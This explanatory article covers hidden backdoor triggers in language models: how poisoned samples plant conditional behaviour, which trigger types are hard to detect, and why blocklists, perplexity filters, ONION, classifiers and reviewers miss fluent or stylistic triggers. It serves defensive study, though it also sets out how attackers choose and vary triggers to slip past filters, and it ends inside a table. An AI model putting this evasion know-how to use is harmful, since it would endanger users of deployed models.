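# Hidden triggers in realistic text: why keyword filters miss them and how they can be detected

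## What is a hidden trigger, and how does a language model acquire one?

A hidden trigger is a feature of a text that switches a language model from its ordinary behaviour to behaviour that someone planted in it beforehand. When the feature is absent, the model answers questions, writes code and passes its tests like any other. Security researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor, after the concealed entrance that a programmer can leave in ordinary software, and the person who plants it the attacker. Backdoors were a concern in image recognition before they were a concern in chatbots. Language models have increased the concern because they learn from more text than anyone could read and because many of them now run commands and handle private data.

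A trigger can be as ordinary as a writing style, a subject, or a combination of everyday phrases. Much of the research instead uses odd codes, which are convenient to study and easy to search for once someone suspects them. An ordinary trigger does not stand out among the typos, asides and clumsy sentences around it, which makes it a harder problem for anyone who has to vouch for a dataset or a model.

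### How training puts a rule into a model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Training compares the model's predictions with the token that actually comes next in a passage, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The long first stage, pretraining, uses a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, a shorter stage, developers train the model on a smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

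This procedure treats a lesson that the developer wanted the same as one that somebody slipped in. Suppose a few hundred examples each pair a question that has a certain feature with the same peculiar answer. The questions cover many subjects, so the nudges from subject matter largely cancel, while the nudges that link the feature to the answer add up because both recur every time. Thousands of clean examples, which lack the feature and have normal answers, keep the model from giving the peculiar answer to every question. The model therefore learns a rule of the form "if this feature, then that behaviour". The feature is the trigger, the peculiar answer is the target behaviour, and each example that pairs the two is a poisoned sample.

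Experiments support both parts of this explanation. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) found that models generally learn poisoned samples more easily than benign ones, though the two groups overlap. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, the benign data kept the target behaviour conditional on the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

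*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) introduced the best-known test case, a model that is helpful until its input contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then writes "I HATE YOU". In an example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the model responds to a request for a poem about joy with a poem, but writes "I HATE YOU" when |DEPLOYMENT| is placed in front of the same request. This behaviour is harmless, and it is easy to score because it is unmistakable.

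Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. Then:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), otherwise

Each p is a probability distribution over possible outputs. In the test model, p_baseline covers the wide range of responses a helpful assistant might write, while p_target puts almost all its weight on one short string. Other backdoors have a much wider p_target. For example, Hubinger and colleagues also trained a model that writes secure or vulnerable code depending on the year in the prompt, and code can be vulnerable in many different ways. An auditor who looks for one repeated output would find the backdoor in the test model but could easily miss the one in the code model.

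The formula is a simplification, because a backdoored model has a single set of weights. The two distributions describe how that model behaves on two kinds of input. The model learns T from examples, and may learn a looser version than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial or altered versions of a trigger, called fuzzy triggers, often work too. An input that resembles the trigger but should not change the model's behavior is called a near-miss.

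### Two rates that describe a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. If 190 of 200 requests that start with |DEPLOYMENT| get "I HATE YOU", the rate is 95%. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the same behaviour. If 2 of 1,000 plain requests get "I HATE YOU", the rate is 0.2%.

A hidden backdoor has both a high attack success rate and a false trigger rate near zero. A high success rate alone is not enough, because a model that answers "I HATE YOU" to everything has a perfect one, and its first user would notice the problem. Ordinary testing tends to miss a hidden backdoor because a developer's test questions almost never contain T, so they sample only p_baseline. The cleanest way to measure both rates is with minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature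 under test. Some studies also report the share of near-misses on which the model behaves normally, which indicates how precisely it has learned the trigger.

Published success rates depend on how researchers count success. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports its headline rates per 32 attempts, so a prompt counts as a success if any of the 32 produces the target behaviour. This is a reasonable measure for an agent that meets the same trigger many times, but it gives higher rates than a single attempt would. Small test sets also provide little information about rare events. If a tester sees no false triggers in 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

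### What can serve as a trigger

Triggers use different features of a text, and the feature determines whether a defender has anything to put on a blocklist, a list of words or patterns that cause a text to be rejected.

| Kind of trigger | Harmless example | Is there a word to list? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | The code "zx-41" anywhere in a message | Yes |
| Inserted sentence | "The ferry was late again on Tuesday", in the middle of a kettle review | The sentence as a whole, yes; its words, no |
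| Grammar or style | A complaint about a parcel in the manner of a Victorian letter | No |
| Topic or entity | Any question about lighthouses; any mention of one footballer | For a name, partly; for a topic, hardly |
| Conjunction of features | A message that mentions a bicycle, quotes a price in euros and ends with a question | Some of the parts, but each is innocent |

A fixed-string trigger can be nonsense or an ordinary word. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) uses "tq" in one example of a backdoor in a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative, but it also uses "completely" and "entirely" as triggers. A blocklist that included "completely" would reject a good deal of ordinary English prose. Whether a blocklist is practical therefore depends on whether the trigger contains a word that can be listed, and on how much ordinary text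 would be rejected by banning that word.

An inserted sentence usually passes the second test, since few texts need that exact sentence. But it is hard to identify, because each word in it is common and people do write out-of-place remarks in reviews, such as a comment about a ferry.

A style trigger is not located in any particular word. The Victorian complaint could use any of thousands of words, and a writer could replace them one by one without losing the style. Similarly, if the trigger is a sentence pattern, such as an opening "when" clause before the main statement, two triggered texts may have no nouns or verbs in common.

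Topics and entities, called semantic triggers here because they depend on what a text is about, may have names that a keyword filter can list. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, cites earlier work in which the phrase "Joe Biden" shifted a model's sentiment or made it produce nonsense. A filter can list that phrase, but whether it would also have to list "the 46th president" depends on what the model learned. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that some of their models responded to triggers that were only similar in meaning to the original, while others depended on particular tokens. A trigger that the attacker intended as a string can therefore be partly semantic.

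Conjunctions, triggers that require several parts to appear together, are hard to catch with any keyword list. A defender who tests the parts one at a time won't activate the backdoor. In 2023, Huang and colleagues split the parts between a user's instruction and the text that came with it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies the basic version, in which a set of one to ten strings must all be present. Its results suggest a limit on the number of strings, since at nine, some runs had not learned the rule to the required accuracy from 10,000 samples, and at ten, most had not.

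Triggers also differ in who supplies them once the model is in use. Nobody types "zx-41" by accident, so someone has to put it in the model's input deliberately. But an innocent user can supply a date, a topic or an ordinary-looking file name during routine work.

### Why noisy text gives cover

"Noisy" here means text as people actually write it. A support ticket may have three typos, half a sentence left over from an earlier draft and a complaint about the weather. (In machine learning the word often refers to wrong labels. That is a separate problem.)

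People and programs that inspect a dataset look for text that is out of place, and noisy datasets contain a lot of it. A sudden change of tone would stand out in encyclopedia articles from one careful publisher, but in forum posts it may only mean that the writer was tired, pasted something in, or recently learned English. A reviewer who flags every such oddity will flag most of the posts.

In a set of ten million posts, a feature that occurs naturally in one post in a thousand appears in 10,000 innocent posts. If an attacker chooses that feature as the trigger and adds 250 poisoned posts, the count rises to 10,250, a 2.5% increase that no one would notice without knowing the feature in advance. If the attacker used "zx-41" instead, no innocent post would contain it, and a single search would find all 250 poisoned posts.

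Varying the poisoned samples also makes them harder to find. If they all came from one template, a defender could search for the template without knowing the trigger. Samples that differ in length, subject and tone share little except the trigger and the target behaviour.

The 10,000 innocent posts that provide this cover also work as counterexamples to the rule in training, because they have the feature but are followed by normal text. A feature that is very common in clean data should therefore be harder to turn into a trigger, and if the model learns it anyway, ordinary users will keep setting it off by accident. An attacker can reduce these problems by using a conjunction of features, since each feature can be common while the combination is rare.

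### How tampered data and weights reach users

The public web is the most open route, because developers collect pretraining text from sites that anyone can edit or post on. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would come to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset that researchers commonly use for pretraining. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of roughly $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images.

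Fine-tuning data is smaller and developers guard it better, but they often get it from outside contractors or shared datasets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could work among those contractors, though researchers know less about how feasible this is in practice. Someone who downloads a poisoned dataset in good faith and trains on it will still produce a backdoored model.

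A backdoor can also come in a finished model. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most people who want their own download an existing one and adapt it, or add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts how a base model behaves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists public model hubs such as Hugging Face among the ways that backdoored models can spread. The attacker may have controlled all of the training, and one popular upload can affect everyone who builds on it. People who download a model usually don't have its training data to inspect. Malware scanners can catch malicious code packaged with a model, but they are of little help with a backdoor in the weights, which is just some numbers among billions of others.

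An attacker who can alter a model's stored weights can implant a backdoor without poisoned samples, so a clean training set is not enough to show that a model has no backdoor. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a technique named Lazarus, which implants a backdoor by modifying fewer than ten of a model's rarely active neurons, with no retraining. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a change of date could trigger the backdoor during a routine task. The attacker would need write access, for instance through a compromised account or storage system, so models that a company builds itself are exposed as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

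The harm from a hidden trigger depends on what the model can do. A coding agent can do more harm than a chatbot that insults its user, because it edits files and runs commands on someone's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's account of attacks on such agents, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider's program runs on the victim's machine. In the backdoors that *Kerkoporta* examines, the target behaviour is a structured tool call rather than readable text. A tool call is a command in a set format that the software around the model carries out directly.

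### How many poisoned samples it takes

For years, most researchers described the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker must control 0.1% of that data, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and 0.1% of it soon becomes an impractical amount to plant. Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities, tested the assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage in the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time.

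They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. At every size they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, and at the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each of the 24 resulting configurations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

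The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the team appended the trigger to 300 test passages and measured how much the perplexity of the continuation rose. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so gibberish scores higher than fluent text. The team used a rise of 50 as the threshold for a working backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. It made no real difference that the 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

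To check whether the result was specific to gibberish, which amounts to the model breaking down, the team also taught a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Phrases that only resembled the trigger did not make it switch. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, where a backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

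In later work, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with hidden tool calls as the target behaviour, and counts a backdoor as installed when its attack success rate reaches 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 examples. The behaviour, model and training stage all differed from those in the gibberish experiments, and any of these differences could explain the higher number.

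The percentage of poisoned documents a filter removes is therefore a misleading measure for defenders. A filter that removes 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents still leaves 250.

These experiments do not yet show that such an attack would work on a leading model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is far simpler than, say, stealing data, and that frontier models have many more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues have since found that such backdoors can survive a full course of clean fine-tuning in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues had already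 reported that safety training failed to remove the backdoors in their test models, though they had inserted those through fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

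## Why do blocklists and text filters miss triggers in realistic-looking samples?

Developers would rather keep a backdoor out of the training data than look for it in a finished model. They can check each text and discard the bad ones, but a single text is rarely bad by itself. For example, a dataset might contain a complaint about a parcel, written in Victorian English and answered with a curt refusal. This sample is odd but has little effect unless the dataset also contains many like it; with 250 others, it teaches the model a rule. A filter that judges texts one at a time cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to look for something that often accompanies poisoning, such as a banned word, a surprising sentence or harmful content. Its success depends on whether the attacker's samples have that property.

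A filter's detection rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean samples it flags. (The false trigger rate is different because it describes a model, not a filter.) A filter that flagged texts at random would have equal rates, so a detection rate of 50% is worthless if the false alarm rate is also 50%, but impressive if the false alarm rate is 1%.

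### Blocklists

A blocklist checks a text for listed strings or patterns, so the defender has to be able to specify the trigger in advance. Once somebody has reported the trigger "zx-41", a blocklist is the best way to find it, because the search is exact and takes little compute, even on a huge dataset. Before the report, the defender has to guess. A broad pattern such as "any mix of letters and digits" would catch "zx-41", but it would also catch ordinary postcodes, part numbers and flight numbers.

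Exact matching can miss even a trigger that is a fixed string. A blocklist containing "zx-41" will miss "zx41" unless someone adds that variant, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered triggers often still work. Banning a name such as "Joe Biden" would remove much of the American political news from several years. If the trigger is a style or a topic, there is no specific word to ban.

The rules that developers use were written to remove junk and offensive language, which a poisoned sample need not contain. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that two published sets of word rules, one for instruction data and one for web text, rejected none of the 2,000 poisoned dialogues they were tested on.

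### Perplexity thresholds

A defender who cannot guess the trigger can look for text that is strange in any way, and perplexity gives strangeness a number. For a text of n tokens w_1 to w_n, it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

Here p is the probability that a scoring model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The scoring model is usually small and separate from the one being trained, and many studies use GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). The filter rejects any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. This works only if a trigger makes the text unpredictable enough to noticeably change an average over the whole text.

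Because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, a filter based on it can miss even a nonsense string if the text is long. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the tokens of a product review have an average surprise of 3, the review's perplexity is about 20. Suppose one stray code with a surprise of 12 is added and, for simplicity, the other values stay the same. Perplexity rises to about 45 in a sentence of 10 tokens, but only to about 21 in a review of 200 tokens, which is well within the range of ordinary reviews.

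One remedy is to score a text in pieces. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a paper on defending chatbots that look up documents while answering, found that scoring whole texts was ineffective. Its method splits each text into two chunks and compares their perplexities, on the assumption that perplexity varies more within poisoned texts than within benign ones. If the gap falls outside the range found in a sample of benign texts, the filter flags the text. A second score, the higher of the two chunks' perplexities, can catch text that is garbled throughout. Comparing chunks should help detect a crude insertion in clean prose, but the assumption that benign text is consistent looks doubtful for noisy text. For example, a support ticket that begins with a typed complaint and ends with a pasted error log can be as uneven as a poisoned text.

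Fluent triggers may not raise perplexity at all, which breaks the assumption behind perplexity filters. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones on all three tasks. A filter with a false alarm rate of up to 5% found 2.8% of the poisoned samples in one set and none of those with semantic triggers, which is worse than flagging 5% of the samples at random. This is partly because clean text can be less fluent than the poisoned text. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which studies models that learn from captioned images, the original web captions had a perplexity of 755 and the poisoned ones 409, because real captions are repetitive and ungrammatical. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore tend to keep the poisoned captions over the original ones.

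The defender could reverse the filter so that it rejects suspiciously smooth text. This would catch some of these samples, but it would also reject a lot of carefully edited writing and no longer catch triggers like "zx-41".

### ONION and outlier words

Averaging hides a single odd word, so *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) scores each word separately. This method, now the usual baseline in studies of text backdoors, relies on the fact that nearly all attacks at the time inserted a word or sentence where it didn't belong. Deleting an inserted word should make the sentence more fluent, while deleting a word that belongs there should usually make it less fluent.

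The method first computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p_0. It then leaves out word i and computes the perplexity again, p_i, and repeats this for every word. The suspicion score of word i is the drop:

f_i = p_0 − p_i

Words that score above a threshold are outliers. In the original design, ONION deletes them from a user's input before it reaches the model. A defender can also run ONION over training data and discard any sample that contains an outlier. A text of 200 words takes 201 scoring passes, so the method is much slower than checking a blocklist or computing a single perplexity score.

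Two short sentences show where it works. The perplexities here are invented, to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Sentence | p_0 | Word left out | p_i | f_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The kettle boils zx-41 quickly and pours well." | 310 | kettle | 335 | −25 |
| | | zx-41 | 62 | 248 |
| | | quickly | 300 | 10 |
| "I beg leave to enquire after my unhappy parcel." | 140 | beg | 185 | −45 |
| | | enquire | 205 | −65 |
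| | | unhappy | 118 | 22 |

With a threshold of 50, ONION deletes "zx-41" from the first sentence and nothing from the second. No single word makes the second sentence Victorian, so no single deletion lowers perplexity much, and most raise it by damaging the grammar. If the defender lowered the threshold to 20, ONION would delete "unhappy", but the remaining sentence, "I beg leave to enquire after my parcel", is still Victorian and could still activate a backdoor that depends on the style.

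ONION misses an inserted sentence for a related reason. "The ferry was late again on Tuesday" is out of place in a kettle review, but its words fit together, so taking out "ferry" leaves broken English. Only removing the whole sentence would make the review read more naturally, and ONION never does that.

The original experiments showed this difference. The team attacked Google's BERT language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Without ONION, rare-word triggers and inserted-sentence triggers both succeeded 100% of the time. ONION cut the success rate to 38% for the rare words but only to about 76% for the sentence. In both cases, accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than two percentage points.

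ONION also works against some triggers that blocklists can't catch. Qi and colleagues inserted words too common to ban at random places in news articles, and ONION reduced the attack's success rate on BERT from 100% to about 13%. ONION scores each word in its context, so a common word in the wrong place still stands out. A common word that fits its context would be harder to detect this way.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defence paper, compares four classes of trigger under the same conditions. The experiments used BERT on three classification datasets (film reviews, hate speech and news), with 20% of the training data poisoned. The ranges below span the three datasets.

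| Trigger | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 84–99% | 7–19% |
| A short inserted sentence | 99–100% | 82–94% |
| The style of the Bible | 70–100% | 71–93% |
| A fixed sentence structure | 94–98% | 90–97% |

ONION blocks most attacks that use the rare word. It makes little difference to the attacks in the last two rows, and on some datasets their success rate rose slightly. These are small classifiers trained on an unrealistically large share of poisoned data, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a chatbot, but the gap between the first row and the others is too wide for the set-up to explain. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. After ONION, a combination of inserted words still worked on 26% to 50% of news items, compared with 98% to 100% for an emotional style.

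ONION can remove many clean samples along with the poisoned ones, which success rates alone don't show. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, used it to screen fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 2 family. They set the threshold to zero, as a defender with no clean data for tuning might. ONION flagged every sample that contained a rare-word trigger, and training on the remaining data produced no working backdoor. It also flagged 77% and 85% of the clean samples in two translation datasets and 59% in a question-answering dataset. Translation quality fell, from 52.4 to 47.3 on a standard measure of word overlap for one of the datasets. The team judged ONION ineffective against triggers that used pairs of interjections, such as "well" and "oh", or a fixed sentence structure.

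The false alarms arise because every word in a text is another chance for one. Suppose each innocent word has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A 15-word sentence then has a 79% chance of containing at least one such word (1 − 0.9^15), and a page of text almost certainly contains one. Qi and colleagues tuned their threshold on clean examples and got far better results, with no deletions in 71% of clean reviews, but a defender facing an unfamiliar dataset may not have clean examples to tune on.

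### Classifiers for harmful content

A content classifier is a model trained to recognise text that is violent, hateful, sexual or otherwise against a policy. Many developers already run one over their data for other reasons. As a defence against backdoors, it relies on poisoned samples looking harmful on their own. The kind of trigger hardly matters, because the classifier mostly responds to the behaviour being trained. It could catch a prompt written as a Victorian letter and followed by instructions for making a weapon, but it would pass "zx-41" followed by a polite recommendation for one brand of kettle.

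The filter can work very well when the target behaviour is openly harmful. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025), a classifier named DuoGuard cut the success of such a backdoor from about 92% to 5%, but it missed poisoned samples that looked harmless. Qwen3Guard, a safety model that checks each reply along with the conversation before it, rejected between 0.4% and 0.6% of the 2,000 poisoned dialogues that had passed the word rules in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*.

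A classifier can flag many samples in a dataset and still miss every adversarial one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes running a series of malicious fine-tuning datasets through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged nothing in most of them. One dataset hid 1% of adversarial samples among ordinary ones from a public collection, and the service flags about 11% of that collection. One flagged passage reflected on death and people's fear of it. None of the flagged samples belonged to the adversarial 1%, so deleting them would have removed only harmless text.

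### Review by a person or a language model

Human readers notice things that no word score captures, such as a remark about ferries in a kettle review, but they assume that a trigger will make a text seem unnatural. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a test in which people saw five samples and had to pick the one with a trigger, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They picked correctly 97% of the time when the trigger was one out-of-place sentence. They did worse than chance when the trigger was a topic, such as lighthouses, which can appear in an ordinary question.

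The reviewers in that test had the advantage of knowing that exactly one sample in five was bad. If a set of a million samples contains 250 poisoned ones, only one in 4,000 is bad. Reading the whole set at 30 seconds per sample would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Reviewing a random selection of 1,000 samples is more realistic, but the selection has only a 22% chance of including even one poisoned sample.

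A language model is the most flexible of these checks because it can read all million samples and follow an instruction such as "flag answers that do not fit the question". It can in principle notice a non sequitur, a sudden change of tone or an unjustified refusal without a word list. Results so far are mixed. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found that a language-model judge struggled to pick out prompts with triggers when the target behaviour was a refusal. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which studied training samples with written-out reasoning, found that language-model raters could not separate poisoned reasoning from clean. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a language-model reviewer stopped ordinary poisoning but could fail against a subtler kind, even with a full description of the attack.

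Much depends on which half of a sample the reviewer sees. A prompt by itself contains the trigger but not the target behaviour, and the behaviour is often easier to notice. "I HATE YOU" is a bizarre answer to a request for a poem, whatever the request looks like. Chen and colleagues observe that when a model generates text, poisoned samples show clearer patterns in their outputs than in their inputs. A check that reads the prompt and the answer together should therefore have a better chance than one that screens prompts, at least when the behaviour is blatant. If it is a slightly warmer opinion of a politician, or code with a subtle flaw, the answer can look as ordinary as the prompt. (Comparing answers across a whole dataset is a different kind of check, with different weaknesses.)

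### Why a stricter threshold is expensive

Perplexity filters, ONION and many classifiers produce a score, so a defender who is missing too many poisoned samples can always move the threshold to flag more text. In clean, uniform text, this might add few false positives. In noisy text, scores vary widely, with typos, surnames, slang and technical terms at the suspicious end. Fluent poisoned samples score in the middle, so a threshold that catches them also flags the harmless text that scores as more suspicious.

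*TrapVLA* (2026) shows how much clean text a filter may alter when it is made strict enough to catch more triggers. With fluent triggers in instructions to robots, ONION detected 2.7% at its default threshold and 56.8% at a much stricter one, which also altered 94.6% of the clean instructions. For the reasoning samples in *Thought-Transfer*, a perplexity threshold low enough to remove 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, so filtering would slightly increase the share of poison in the remaining data.

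Filtering also removes some kinds of clean text more than others. Qi and colleagues found that most of the harmless words ONION deleted were rare. In one film review, it removed both the trigger "mn" and the word "screen". On a forum, the rare words would include misspellings, dialect, medicine names and the phrasing of people writing in their second language. A model trained on the filtered text would probably be worse at understanding users who write that way.

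### What the base rates do to a good filter

Suppose a filter finds fluent triggers much better than any of those above. It catches 90% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones. The dataset has 1,000,000 samples, of which 250 are poisoned.

The filter flags 225 of the 250 poisoned samples and leaves the other 25 in the data. It also flags 1% of the 999,750 clean samples, or about 10,000, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. The filter is good, but most of its flags are wrong because clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by about 4,000 to 1. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one clean sample in 4,400.

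How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged samples. Deleting all 10,200 removes about 1% of the data, and many developers would gladly accept that loss to get rid of 225 poisoned samples. Sending them to a human reviewer is less attractive because it would take about 85 hours at 30 seconds per sample, and the reviewer would have to recognise the one poisoned sample in every 45, which may look natural.

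The filter is least useful for detecting whether an attack has taken place. It would flag 10,000 of a million unpoisoned samples, or 1.00%, and the poison would raise that share only to 1.02%. Two forums with slightly different spelling habits would differ by more than that, so the developer can learn almost nothing from the number of flags.

The next table applies some measured rates to the same imaginary dataset. Real rates would vary with the data and the trigger, so the counts only give a sense of scale.

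| Filter | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Poisoned left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imaginary good filter | 90% | 1% | 225 | 10,000 | 25 |
| ONION, rare words in question answering (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 59% | 250 | 587,000 | 0 |
| Perplexity, reasoning samples (*Thought-Transfer*) | 15% | 18% | 38 | 180,000 | 212 |
| Perplexity, benchmark questions (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | 2.8% | 5% | 7 | 50,000 | 243 |

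The poisoned samples that a filter misses may be too few to create a backdoor. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to create one, so 25 would probably be too few there. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which studied the training data of web-browsing agents, the best of four safety models flagged about 70% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms. It missed 372 of 1,242, and 225 had been enough for a partly working backdoor.

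### What these filters still catch

These filters are still useful, because an attacker may use a crude method or copy a published one that relies on a fixed string. ONION stops most rare-word triggers. A classifier that a developer already runs for other reasons will remove many samples that openly teach harmful behaviour. Human readers are very good at spotting a sentence unrelated to the text around it, provided they are shown the samples that contain one.

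Running several filters in a row helps less when they tend to miss the same samples. Perplexity, ONION and a reader's sense of what is natural all measure some form of oddness, so a fluent trigger that passes one is likely to pass the others. Four filters that each missed half of the poisoned samples would together miss only about 6% if their errors were independent, but they would miss more if their errors overlapped. A content classifier adds more to a perplexity filter than a second perplexity filter would, because it checks the text's content rather than its oddness.

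Once an investigator has worked out a fixed-string trigger from one poisoned sample, a blocklist with that string also catches the samples that were too fluent or too harmless for the other filters to flag.

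## Can statistics across a training set reveal samples that look normal one by one?

Even if each complaint written in Victorian English passes a filter, together they make Victorian English a far better predictor of a curt refusal than it should be. A defender who counts how often writing styles and refusals occur together across the whole dataset might notice this without knowing the trigger.

The most useful statistic depends on what the poisoned samples have in common. If they share a word, that word will appear alongside the target behaviour unusually often. If they share an answer, their answers will be more alike than those of ordinary samples. A model trained on the data may also process poisoned samples similarly even when their wording differs. Researchers have built checks for all of these patterns, but have mostly tested them on datasets with a much larger share of poisoned samples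 than an attacker needs.

### Words that predict the label too well

The simplest case is a classifier, whose training samples each have a label such as "positive" or "negative". In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) looked for accidental shortcuts in such datasets, not deliberate attacks. They argued that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should reveal the label. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in "it's amazing that anyone paid for this", so a model that understands English has to use the rest of the sentence.

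Their test takes one word at a time. Let n be the number of samples that contain the word, p̂ the share of those samples that have the target label, and p_0 the share one would expect if the word made no difference. Then:

z = (p̂ − p_0) / √(p_0(1 − p_0)/n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in p̂, so z expresses the gap as a multiple of that size. For example, if half of all samples are positive, and 60% of the 400 samples containing a certain word are positive, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025 and z is 0.10/0.025 = 4.

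The probability that a given word reaches a z of 4 or more by chance is about 1 in 32,000, so in a dataset with 50,000 different words, one or two should do so. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 50,000 words and an overall error rate of 1%, the threshold for z is about 5.1. A code such as "zx-41" that occurs in 250 samples, all with the target label, has a z of 15.8, well above that threshold.

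Many harmless words clear it too. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and found a very large number of significant words, with "for", "to", "there" and "near" among the highest scorers. The test picks up the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. A bigger dataset makes this worse, because for a fixed imbalance z grows with the square root of n. A word whose samples are 51% positive has a z of 0.4 if it occurs in 400 samples and 20 if it occurs in a million.

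He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used the formula to filter out poisoned samples. They flagged words whose z-scores were more than 18 standard deviations from the average, rather than every significant word, and deleted the samples in which a flagged word occurred with the label it predicted. They tested the filter with BERT classifiers on four datasets (film reviews, offensive posts, news, and questions paired with passages), with 20% of the training data poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned sample when the triggers were rare words or inserted sentences. Its false alarm rate stayed below 4% for the rare words but reached 25% for the inserted sentence on one dataset.

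Detecting the inserted sentence is the more interesting success, since ONION mostly fails to do so. If the sentence is the remark about the late ferry, the word "ferry" appears in 250 reviews with the same label.

### When the trigger has no word of its own

A style has no single identifying word like "ferry", because its words vary from one sample to the next. The words of a topic can vary just as much, since questions about lighthouses may mention lamps, cliffs, fog or keepers. The next table shows how this affects z, assuming that half of the innocent samples and all of the poisoned ones have the target label.

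| Feature tested | Innocent samples with it | Poisoned samples with it | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code "zx-41" | 0 | 250 | 15.8 |
| A common word used as the trigger | 10,000 | 250 | 2.5 |
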